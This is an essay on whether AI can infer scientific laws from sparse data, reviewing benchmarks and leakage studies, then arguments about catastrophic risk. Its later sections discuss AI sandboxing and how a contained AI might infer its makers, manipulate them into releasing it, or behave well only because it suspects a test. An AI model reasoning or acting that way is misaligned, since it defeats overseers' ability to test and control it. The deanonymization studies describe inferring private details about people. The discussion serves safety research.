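The science scores are for the models before they were trained to follow instructions, and the history scores are for versions trained to do so. On the harder science questions, Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, got 51.6 per cent. A model that can't answer questions written for schoolchildren was unlikely to discover relativity, so we can learn very little from its failure about whether the clues were sufficient.

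### Knowledge from after the cutoff

If one of these models did produce general relativity, people would suspect that its training data had included some account of the theory. In an online discussion of the idea, a commenter, eqmvii, listed several ways later knowledge could get into a collection of old texts, including misdated documents, footnotes, annotations and catalogue entries.

Luo and colleagues looked for this leakage using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event and its date. The models trained on old texts assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly worked, but individual leaks may not show up in an average.

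They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events, and another AI marked the answers. TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6 per cent of the events after 1913, or about seven. Its correct answers included the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to library volumes from long-running series. The catalogue dated these volumes by the year their series began, so some printed decades later had passed the filter. Later text leaked into Talkie's training data too, since the model can name the American president of 1936, and 张 says it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

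These percentages probably understate how much later material was in the models' training text. By the same lenient standard, TypewriterLM gave correct information about only 20.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff, so it fails to reproduce most of what it was trained on. If it reproduced leaked events at the same rate, about 3 per cent of the later events would have been in its training text. The corresponding figure for talkie is 1.7 per cent. But the questions described the events, so some correct answers could have been guesses.

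A list of historical events is also a poor test for leaked physics, because a single misdated encyclopedia article could explain the central idea of general relativity. Ideally, testers would search the training text for the discovery itself and for hints that only make sense to someone who knows it.

Later knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. Hla's model learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely, and those answers could have conveyed modern ideas even if they never mentioned modern physics. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM at this stage only on answers made of words from a particular old document, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This restriction is a much stricter safeguard, although a modern model still helped write some of the questions.

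### Famous discoveries in disguise

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by using a modern model and disguising the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model had to decide which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing physics. The researchers took three cases from history and made up two more, and they gave the model each case 12 times in each form.

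One of the historical cases compared Einstein's special relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which used the same equations but kept the ether, an undetectable medium for light. In another, distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected, either because dark energy was speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was blocking their light.

The model chose correctly in 87 per cent of the 60 trials when the researchers used the real names, but its score fell to 48 per cent, about the same as a coin toss, when they replaced every name with a meaningless label. Removing the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data made little difference. The paper concludes that in these cases the model behaved as though it was remembering the answer rather than judging the explanations.

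The two invented cases make that conclusion less secure. The model could not have remembered them from history books, yet its score on them fell from 83 to 25 per cent, a larger drop than the average. Real names also carry meaning, which may have helped the model understand the problem. The test used only five questions, each repeated 12 times, so the result could easily change with another five cases.

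The model got relativity right every time, even when the names were replaced. The researchers think it recognized the formula, which contains the square root of one minus the speed squared. Replacing the names is therefore not enough to make a famous discovery a fair test. The model also had to choose between two explanations, which is the part of discovery that Zahavy thinks language models can already do.

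Another experiment in the same paper required the model to propose the explanation itself. The researchers hid an extra wave, sin 3*x*, in some data and asked the model for terms that might account for the difference. In three runs, it offered sin π*x*, sin 2π*x*, sin 3.7*x* and similar terms, but never sin 3*x*. When the researchers supplied the right term, their checking program found that it explained 97 per cent of the pattern, compared with 68 per cent for sin 2.9*x*. The data clearly contained the answer, and an ordinary curve-fitting program would have found it easily, but the model was not good at guessing which terms to test.

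### What failure and success would mean

Machina Mirabilis failed despite being trained on 22 billion tokens, which would take a person nearly 400 years to read at eight hours a day. Einstein can't have read even a tenth as much before 1915. Present methods evidently learn much less from a given amount of text than a person does. But we can't infer from the failure of such a weak system how much a superintelligence would learn from the same texts.

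The obvious next step is to build a much larger model with an early cutoff, but only a limited amount of historical text exists. If current methods need more text than survives from before 1911, Hassabis's experiment may have to wait for an AI that can learn from less.

AI's poor record at finding deep theories may also be due to how few researchers have tried to make it find them. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI finding solutions and equations, but only a question mark for frameworks, the category that includes general relativity. Early discovery programs looked for equations, whereas many of the best-known recent systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, make excellent predictions without offering a theory.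 Shalyt and colleagues attribute this shift to human incentives and practical choices rather than to a law about what AI can do.

In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through cases. But he says it was still combining ideas from the existing literature, and that Einstein's breakthrough was of a different order. Einstein also combined existing ideas, including Riemann's geometry and Maxwell's concept of a field, so the difference may be partly one of degree.

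If a model with an early training cutoff did find general relativity, the graders would first have to check how much help it had received. If it wrote a thousand theories and physicists picked out the correct one, their choice would supply about ten bits of the answer. Asking the model about gravity would also help, because it would learn that gravity was the problem worth working on, when almost everyone in 1907 thought Newton's law was satisfactory.

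The training text would provide much more, including centuries of observations that astronomers and physicists had chosen to make, checked for errors and turned into equations. In the same online discussion as eqmvii, the writer gwern pointed out that people may also have preserved, printed and scanned certain documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. Even a collection with no leaks would then favour the texts that mattered later.

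A fair pass would still strongly support *Einstein's Speed*. It would show that a machine can use known laws to predict an unknown one with hardly any new measurements. If the machine were a language model, the pass would also refute Zahavy's claim about such models. It would do little to support the webcam claim, because a reasoner with three frames of a falling apple has no known laws to start from.

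## What AI systems recover from limited observations

A language model recognized relativity from its formula even when the names in the famous problem were hidden. A safer test is to invent a law, which the model can't have read about, and let the model observe a world that follows it. Several groups have done this with recent models, usually with a limit on the number of observations.

Older programs for finding laws had an easier task because they were given the relevant variables. *AI Feynman*, which the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, recovered all 100 equations they had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, whereas earlier software recovered 71. But each equation came as a table of numbers with a column for every variable. A program that receives two masses, a distance and a force in separate columns doesn't have to discover that mass exists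 or that it is relevant to gravity.

### Good predictions without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a neural network a task more like Kepler's. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's law of gravity and trained the network to predict each planet's next position. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. Its training data contained planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, but no masses or forces. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

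To test whether the network had also learned about gravity, the team trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarized its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, and three did not involve distance. When the team instead trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

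Part of this failure may come from the test. The simulated planets don't pull on each other, and a planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its path around a much heavier star. The orbits therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which anyone would need to calculate the force on it. The comparison model received the masses directly. Still, a network that had found Newton's law and lacked only the masses should have produced forces that weaken with the square of the distance along each orbit, and this one did not. (The odd formulas are probably not laws that the network believed in. A formula search always returns something, even when the numbers follow no simple rule.)

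*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the trouble to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, which taught the network to cope with its own mistakes. They also gave every star the same mass and left out the planet's mass, which avoided the problem of the missing masses.

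What Liu and colleagues' network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. When it could use up to 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, but the force only roughly. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Rewarding a network only for predicting these orbits would therefore do little to favor learning the force. As with AI Feynman, people who knew the answer supplied an important part of it. The researchers steered the network toward the force by limiting its memory to two positions, a number they chose because they knew Newton's law needs no more. They also had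 to know about force to look for it inside the network.

### Gravity with a different exponent

Language models can write down the laws they infer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a benchmark of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task is based on an altered version of a real law. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses the inputs for each experiment, receives the result, and has to state the formula. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the tasks give the model the relevant variables from the start.

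A model that has guessed that gravity follows a power of the distance can find the exponent from two exact measurements. If it doubles the distance and changes nothing else, ordinary gravity falls to a quarter of its strength, while the altered gravity, which weakens with the 1.5 power of the distance, falls by a factor of 2.83.

In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tested how few measurements two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, needed to recover laws. In their procedure, an ordinary program varies one input at a time and tells the model how strongly the result depends on each. The model proposes formulas, and the program picks a few more measurements, for example where the formulas disagree. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-4.1 recovered 31 laws in 72 attempts, or 43 per cent, using an average of 8.9 measurements. When it chose its own measurements without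 this help, it recovered 9 laws in 24 attempts, or 38 per cent, using an average of 43 measurements.

It's unclear whether the program's way of choosing measurements reduced the number it needed. Choosing them at random after the first few led to 11 correct laws in 24 attempts, compared with 10 for each of the two methods based on disagreement. The automatic calculations and the strict limit on each batch of experiments may have mattered more. The models failed to recover the altered laws for harmonic motion, polarized light and one quantum formula in every version of the procedure.

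None of these measurements contained any noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which used NewtonBench with newer models, also left noise out. Without noise, a few measurements can contain much more information. Nine results with 15 correct digits each contain about 450 bits of data, whereas nine readings accurate to 1 per cent contain only around 60.

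### A dozen sentences about another world

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) replaced the measurements with 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what an observer would see. In the simplest of the three worlds, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so one description is of a block that moves at full speed the instant a steady pull begins. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and carts stop when nobody pushes them. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the warmth of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

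The model first had to find a short set of rules that explained all the descriptions. In later sessions it had to restate its rules precisely, predict new cases and look for errors in its own work. Zhang ran three leading models through each world five times.

| Successes out of five | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force produces speed: found the rules | 5 | 5 | 1 |
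| Force produces speed: passed overall | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle: found the rules | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Aristotle: passed overall | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World: found the rules | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Decay World: passed overall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall scores understate how well the models did at inference. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but three of those attempts failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organized. Across the three worlds, the models found acceptable rules in 28 of 45 attempts, working from about a dozen sentences each time.

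Some of the failures in Aristotle's world are also debatable. Carts do stop when nobody pushes them, and a crumpled ball does reach the ground before a flat sheet of the same weight. Newton's laws explain both with friction and air resistance, so a model that proposed Newtonian rules could have been right about the observations. Zhang counted this as a failure because the test was whether the model could set its usual physics aside. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the model drew a bad inference.

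Decay World gives better evidence that earlier knowledge can mislead. In 60 numerical predictions, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got the amount wrong 23 times. Their most common error was to assume that energy was the quantity decaying and calculate the rest from that. One of the descriptions says that a spring's swing shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, a loss of about 1 per cent a second. If the spring's energy shrank at that rate instead, the swing would still be 6.1 centimetres after 100 seconds, because energy depends on the square of the swing. The models had the numbers to avoid this mistake, and in many attempts they had already stated the correct rule.

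They were also poor at noticing such errors. In each world, at least two-thirds of the reviews of faulty attempts wrongly reported no earlier mistake.

Zhang's experiment is small, with one author and five attempts per model in each world. The descriptions also contain considerable hidden help. Somebody had already chosen to mention pace, weight and pushing and to leave out the colour of the block, whereas a camera in the same room would record all of these.

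### Known formulas and new terms

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tried to separate memory from inference. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and altered a published formula in each, usually by adding to it. For example, they took a law for how the ground shakes in an earthquake and added a term for the energy that rock absorbs as seismic waves pass through it. They then built a simulator that follows the altered law, with noise based on the scatter in real data.

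The model starts with no data but knows the scientific context and the names of the variables. It can run up to ten batches of experiments, which allows at least 100 different settings and often many more, with up to three readings of each. It can also write code to analyse the results. The experiments can yield far more data than the nine measurements in Mandve and Fernando's experiment, though noise makes each reading less informative.

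On average, the 14 models found the complete altered law about one time in eight. GPT-6 found it in 42 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, never found it.

The team had also checked which published formulas the models could write down from memory, given only the names of the inputs and outputs. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were known to every model and 46 to none. When every model knew the published formula, they recovered at least that part of the law 92 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when none did. In both cases, they found the complete law only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. For example, all 14 models recovered the familiar law for how a liquid absorbs light, but none found what the team had added to it.

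Memory therefore seems to have helped with the old part of a law but not with the new part. The evidence isn't conclusive, because famous formulas are often simple, which would also make them easier to find in data. The best sign of real inference here is that GPT-6 found the complete law in 39 per cent of the problems whose published formula no model could recall, almost as often as in the whole set. Even in those problems, though, it had prior knowledge of the kinds of terms scientists tend to put in such formulas.

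*SuperARC*, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues first posted in 2025, removes the scientific context and gives language models short sequences of digits to continue or to reproduce with a program. Its scoring uses the same theory as Solomonoff induction, so a program that captures the pattern scores higher than one that just lists the digits. The researchers report that their own method beat the language models on short binary sequences, and that newer language models improved only slightly and unreliably. Their method can infer a lot from a short string partly because they had already done much of the search by running an enormous number of tiny programs and recording the output.

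### Nobody says what to look for

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) requires more planning, because the model must decide how to use a limited number of observations of simulated bodies that attract each other, sometimes under altered gravity. But the model is still given a question, whereas a reasoner watching a webcam would have to work out for itself what needed explaining.

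Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put models in a simulated glass room with some balls and boxes, and told them only to explore. In each of 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. In one, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together. Each model received the positions and movements of the objects as numbers. It had up to 100 turns to push, throw or hold things, and could build its own instruments, such as a pendulum.

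To count as a discovery, a report had to describe the altered law correctly, including when it applied, and the model's experiments had to support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent), and the other 11 models made none.

Much of Astra's lead comes from the second requirement, the check on evidence. Claude Opus 5 described the law correctly in seven runs and Astra in eight, but none of Claude's reports passed that check, while 41 of Astra's did. The two OpenAI models in the test scored highest on the check, and the judge was a third OpenAI model. This may be a coincidence, but the test is worth repeating with a different judge.

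Some of Astra's experiments were very good. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been switching to the other colour. To find out, Astra made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, so the balls were swapping. In another room, a force pushed a red ball north, except for a short time after the model had pushed or thrown something. Astra noticed that the ball had started moving again by itself, postponed its planned action, and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan.

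When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each room, its discoveries rose from seven to twelve. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way. Without the ability to build instruments, it made only two discoveries. Even with ample opportunity to collect data, it missed most of the laws. It often reported something true but incomplete, such as that two particular balls attract each other, without finding out how the attraction changes with distance.

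The models also reported laws that didn't exist. In a fifteenth room, which had ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports because they claimed an altered law or gave an explanation the experiments didn't support. One model decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball had rolled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

### Where a photograph was taken

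AI systems do much better with limited information about the familiar world. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a scene from Google Street View and guess where it is. Haas, Skreta and colleagues trained a system called PIGEON on such scenes and described it in a 2024 paper. It placed more than 40 per cent of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot and won all six matches against one of the world's best players.

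General-purpose models can now work out where a photograph was taken without special training for GeoGuessr, a game based on that task. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, in a match he set up. One match is weak evidence, but *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 11 models on 500 photographs and found that they consistently outperformed non-experts.

Locating a photograph to within 25 kilometres takes only about 16 bits of evidence if every place on land is equally likely beforehand, because the Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land and a circle of that radius covers about 2,000. Even a webcam frame can hold far more information than that. The difficulty is knowing what the details mean. The shape of a roadside post helps identify the country only if the viewer knows which countries use such posts. PIGEON still missed by more than 25 kilometres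 in over half of its guesses, and probably no system could locate a close-up of a plain white wall.

### What a few comments reveal about their writer

Language models can also infer a good deal about a writer from short texts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models comments from real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as the writer's age, sex, income and location. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with the human labels 85 per cent of the time on its first guess and 95 per cent of the time within its first three. With a search engine and some information that the models didn't see, the human labellers could often infer the same details, but they took about 240 times as long.

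In one of the paper's examples, a commuter mentions waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. If people there use the phrase 1,000 times as often as people elsewhere, it provides about ten bits of evidence for Melbourne. Only a reader who has come across hook turns can use that evidence.

Identifying the writer takes more information, about 33 bits to pick one person out of eight billion. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous accounts with other profiles of the same people. In their best result, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, and one in ten of its proposed matches was wrong. The best older method found almost none at that error rate. But the accounts often contained long comment histories, so the result doesn't show that a model can identify a stranger from a single paragraph.

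### The unnamed city

A 2024 experiment helps show where the extra information comes from. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, labeled only with a number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer questions about it.

Distances to known cities can locate another city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around a known city, a second usually leaves two points, and a third determines which one is correct. The model had many more than three distances. But the distances alone give only a point on a globe. The model could connect that point with France and its food because it had read about them long before the experiment. It needed the distances only to identify which of the cities it already knew was meant.

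Later work supports this reading. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many published examples, this kind of training had roughly the same effect inside a model as adding one fixed push towards a concept the model already had. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complicated. Vafa and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of a model combining scattered information, but don't take it as proof that the model has a consistent picture of the world.

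### Little data now and little data overall

A model that locates a photograph is given little data with the question, but it was trained on an enormous amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person roughly a quarter of a million years to read at eight hours a day. The text describes many roads, posts and accents. People had already sorted most of it into countries, names and explanations, so the photograph only has to supply the last 16 bits of information needed to locate it.

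The same applies, less obviously, to the invented worlds. GPT-4.1 could find an altered law of gravity from about nine measurements because training had already given it knowledge of forces, distances and powers. The orbit network had 20 billion tokens but almost no earlier knowledge, and it didn't find the ordinary law. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4.1 is much larger and received labelled variables. A better experiment would test the same network in the same invented world with and without earlier training on human writing. None of these studies did that. Huang's comparison of remembered and unfamiliar formulas comes closest, and it suggests that earlier knowledge helps most with whatever the new world shares with the familiar one.

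Prior knowledge is a handicap when the world being studied differs from the one the model learned about. In Zhang's first world, Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to ordinary physics in four of its five attempts, although the descriptions contradicted ordinary physics. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner that does well with little data must favour some worlds over others. Models trained on human writing favour our world, which is usually an advantage because a superintelligence would also operate in it.

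Yudkowsky's webcam claim is about a superintelligence with little data overall, only three frames of an apple and nothing else to draw on, so success at locating photographs is no evidence for it. The orbit network comes closer to testing the claim, but a small network's failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and Liu's follow-up showed that the result depends heavily on a few design choices. The models with a historical cutoff test the claim more closely than photo location does, but less closely than the orbit network.

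Any superintelligence people actually build will probably have been trained on most of what people have written. It would then need little data with each question, and the results with photographs and comments show that little data can already be enough to infer some particular facts. Most of those facts have been recorded in another form. For example, the model can tell that a road is in Chile because many people have photographed Chilean roads. When GPT-6 had to find a law that nobody had written down, it had at least 100 settings to measure, a list of the relevant variables and a related formula to start from, but it still missed part of the law more than half the time.

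## What the claim supports in arguments about catastrophic risk

The idea that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little data matters to two arguments about catastrophic risk. The first is that people could not make a superintelligence safe by hiding their existence from it. The second is that it could develop technology that would let it overpower everyone else, with so few experiments that people would have little chance to stop it. *That Alien Message* illustrates both arguments with a story in which humans work out who is simulating them and then build machines in the aliens' world.

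### A simulated world with no way out

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating AI inside a simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk, lists his rules, which include going slowly and giving the AI no way out and no input from outside. People could watch the simulation, but the AI must not find out how they reacted, because it could use their reactions to learn how to persuade them to release it.

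By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. People can benefit from an AI only if they observe it, and what they observe can influence them. An AI that had read human texts could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would get it released, even if it never spoke to anyone. Its makers would therefore have to keep information about themselves out of the simulated world. Even then, a superintelligence might learn something about them from quirks in the world they designed. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early, weaker systems.

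Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, made a fuller case for keeping AIs ignorant in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He wants to raise human-level AIs in something like a fantasy game, with magic in place of technology. The AIs would grow up, compete for power and die there, while researchers watched whether the winner used its power to save the world or destroy it. The AIs would never learn what a computer or a simulation is. If an AI seemed risky, the researchers would take only a score out of its world.

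Cannell argues that an AI raised this way would not be dangerous, however good its design, because what a mind can do in practice depends on its training data. He suggests that if Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. Modern people, by contrast, have inherited the knowledge of 100 billion earlier lives.

His proposal is for human-level AI. In a footnote, he concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer "the rough shape of the outer world" from a single short lifetime. He thinks this would take about as much computing power as a civilization has, and that people would notice. He also thinks a well-designed world might reveal very little. For example, a superintelligence that knew only an Atari game could simulate universes in which somebody makes such a game, but in most of them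 the makers would be aliens.

A typical early Atari cartridge held four kilobytes, or about 33,000 bits, so a game on one can't contain more information than that about anything, including the people who wrote it. Cannell's fantasy worlds would reveal far more about humans. He suggests that human writers design them and language models fill in the details, down to minor characters and blades of grass. Those models learned from human writing, so nearly everything in these worlds would be correlated with human culture.

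### Traces of the designers

A detail of the simulated world is a useful clue about its makers only if nothing inside that world explains it. If the inhabitants had ten fingers, they could learn little about their makers from the fact that they count in tens. But a proverb about an animal that has never lived in their world would be hard to explain, and a language model could easily include one by mistake. Luo and colleagues took great care to train a model only on texts from before 1914, and it still showed knowledge of a 1964 law.

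Chalmers noticed a subtler clue that a world is simulated. To save computing power, the makers could give the world simple physics and run its inhabitants' minds separately, as video games do. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their heads. Chalmers thinks they would probably conclude that mind and matter are different substances. They might also correctly suspect that their thinking was happening elsewhere.

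In an online discussion of simulated worlds, a critic compared the plan to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult. A defender replied that *That Alien Message* depends on the aliens revealing themselves, which they would not do if information entered the simulation only once, during its construction. The defender thought we are probably in a simulation too, but doubted that our universe contains enough information for us to learn much about what is outside it.

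The data processing inequality supports the defender in principle. If nothing in the AI's world or in its own design is correlated with its makers, it cannot learn what they are like, however intelligent it is. But the makers would have to be sure that no such correlation exists, and a better reasoner might find clues they had missed. Krauss and Scherrer thought that astronomers in the far future would have no evidence of the universe's expansion, but Loeb later realised that stars escaping from the galaxy could provide it. A simpler world would leave fewer traces of the makers, but it would also be a poorer test, because good behaviour in an Atari game is little evidence of how an AI would treat people.

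### How much the AI has to infer

An AI can suspect that it has makers without any evidence, and this is already a problem for Cannell's purpose. Suppose an AI would gain 1 point by betraying the others if nobody is watching, but expects to lose 200 if its life is a test. If it gives the test a probability of only 1 per cent, betrayal is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200, or about −1 point. The AI will behave well, and the researchers will learn nothing about what it would do if it felt safe. Cannell considers this suspicion a harder problem than escape, because people have so often come to believe in a god who judges them after death. He wants to design worlds whose religions don't reward altruism.

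To manipulate its makers, an AI would usually need to know, or at least have evidence for, particular facts about them, such as what they want and what frightens them. It would have to infer these from whatever traces the makers had left. Chalmers suggests that it might instead find strategies that work on many kinds of makers, which would take less evidence. But a strategy that must work on unknown aliens as well as people is presumably harder to find than one aimed at people.

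Even if the webcam claim were true, it would not show that a superintelligence inside a simulation could infer the physics of the world outside. The claim concerns a camera in our world, where the apple obeys the laws that the reasoner is trying to find. The makers of a simulation can choose whatever laws they like for the objects in it, so a reasoner could establish those laws perfectly and still have no idea whether gravity exists outside.

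Today's leading systems don't need to infer that people exist, because developers train them on human knowledge, the "precious, dangerous data bounty" that Cannell warned against giving to untested AI. The experiments with Reddit comments showed that such models can also learn a fair amount about particular people from a few lines of text.

### The case for needing few experiments

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Part of their argument is that a superintelligence could invent new technology quickly. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for experimental results.

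They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, if a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people will still need slightly more than a year.

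To do much better, the machine must spend less time waiting for tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways. It could find the answer in earlier observations or replace a test with a simulation. It could find quicker tests, run many at once, or build faster equipment. It could also run complicated tests whose results are hard to interpret, since a fast thinker could interpret them quickly.

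For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated, and a test takes a day. A laboratory that tested the samples separately on one machine could need years. A cleverer laboratory would give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, one for each digit, putting a little of each sample into the pools for the digits where its number has a 1. Ten machines could test all the pools on the same day, and the results would give the digits of the contaminated sample's number. This method needs ten tests instead of about a thousand, but they still take a day. No method could rely on fewer than ten yes-or-no results, because nine can distinguish only 512 samples.

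Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. Better methods and equipment made this possible, but the researchers still had to read the genome's roughly three billion letters from DNA, because nobody could have worked out their order by thinking. The example is good evidence that clever people can speed up measurement, but not that they can do without it.

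Another suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. According to the supplement, engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. By most accounts, though, it was a single clock with a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on. Designing for every answer works well for one yes-or-no question. With ten independent questions there are 1,024 combinations of answers, and a device that works under all of them may be impossible. This approach also doesn't cover answers the designer never thought of.

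### Einstein and the eclipse

The supplement uses Einstein to argue that good reasoners can do without new experiments. It says general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until the eclipse of 1919, and that this did not hold up real progress because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. If astronomers had been in a hurry, they could also have looked for the effects of black holes, or compared clocks on satellites, which would have taken less than a day. But comparing clocks on satellites requires rockets and atomic clocks, which took a great many experiments to develop.

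The figure of eight years is also misleading. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had only a preliminary calculation, which gave half the correct bending of starlight. His *Entwurf* theory of 1913 gave the same wrong answer. German astronomers went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russian authorities detained them. If they had succeeded, they could have shown Einstein that the *Entwurf* theory was wrong more than a year before he gave it up.

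On the other hand, Mercury's orbit already contradicted the *Entwurf* theory, and Einstein knew the figures. A better reasoner might have abandoned the theory in 1913 without any eclipse observations. This example of under-used data probably supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own example does.

### Thinkism

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could discover how the human body works just by reading the existing literature. Experiments on living things take time because cells grow and age at their own speed. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

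The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that even the whole internet is a finite amount of data. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect real-world feedback to limit the speed of innovation. They add that much of the error in some tasks, such as forecasting political events, may be impossible to remove, which would leave even a superintelligence little room to beat well-trained people.

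Kelly overstates his point about the collider. Better analysis of existing data can produce new results, as when Holman and colleagues identified a large body beyond Neptune and then found it in images taken years earlier. His argument is stronger when the relevant data don't exist. If nobody has tested how a certain material behaves after ten years in seawater, existing records may not contain the answer.

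Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, takes a position between these two camps in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five limits on the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have too little data to choose between their many theories. He thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing better experiments. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

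The speed Amodei describes would be roughly ten times normal, which is not reassuring. It is still slow compared with the takeover in *That Alien Message*, where the humans have far longer to think than the aliens have to react. At Amodei's speed, people would have years to notice what was happening, though they might not use that time well.

### What simulation can replace

Kelly also doubts that simulations can replace many experiments. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and researchers have to check against reality that the missing part didn't matter. He says this check must happen in real time, but that isn't always true. Laskar simulated 200 million years of planetary motion in a few hours, and astronomers checked the result against more detailed calculations and traces in old rocks.

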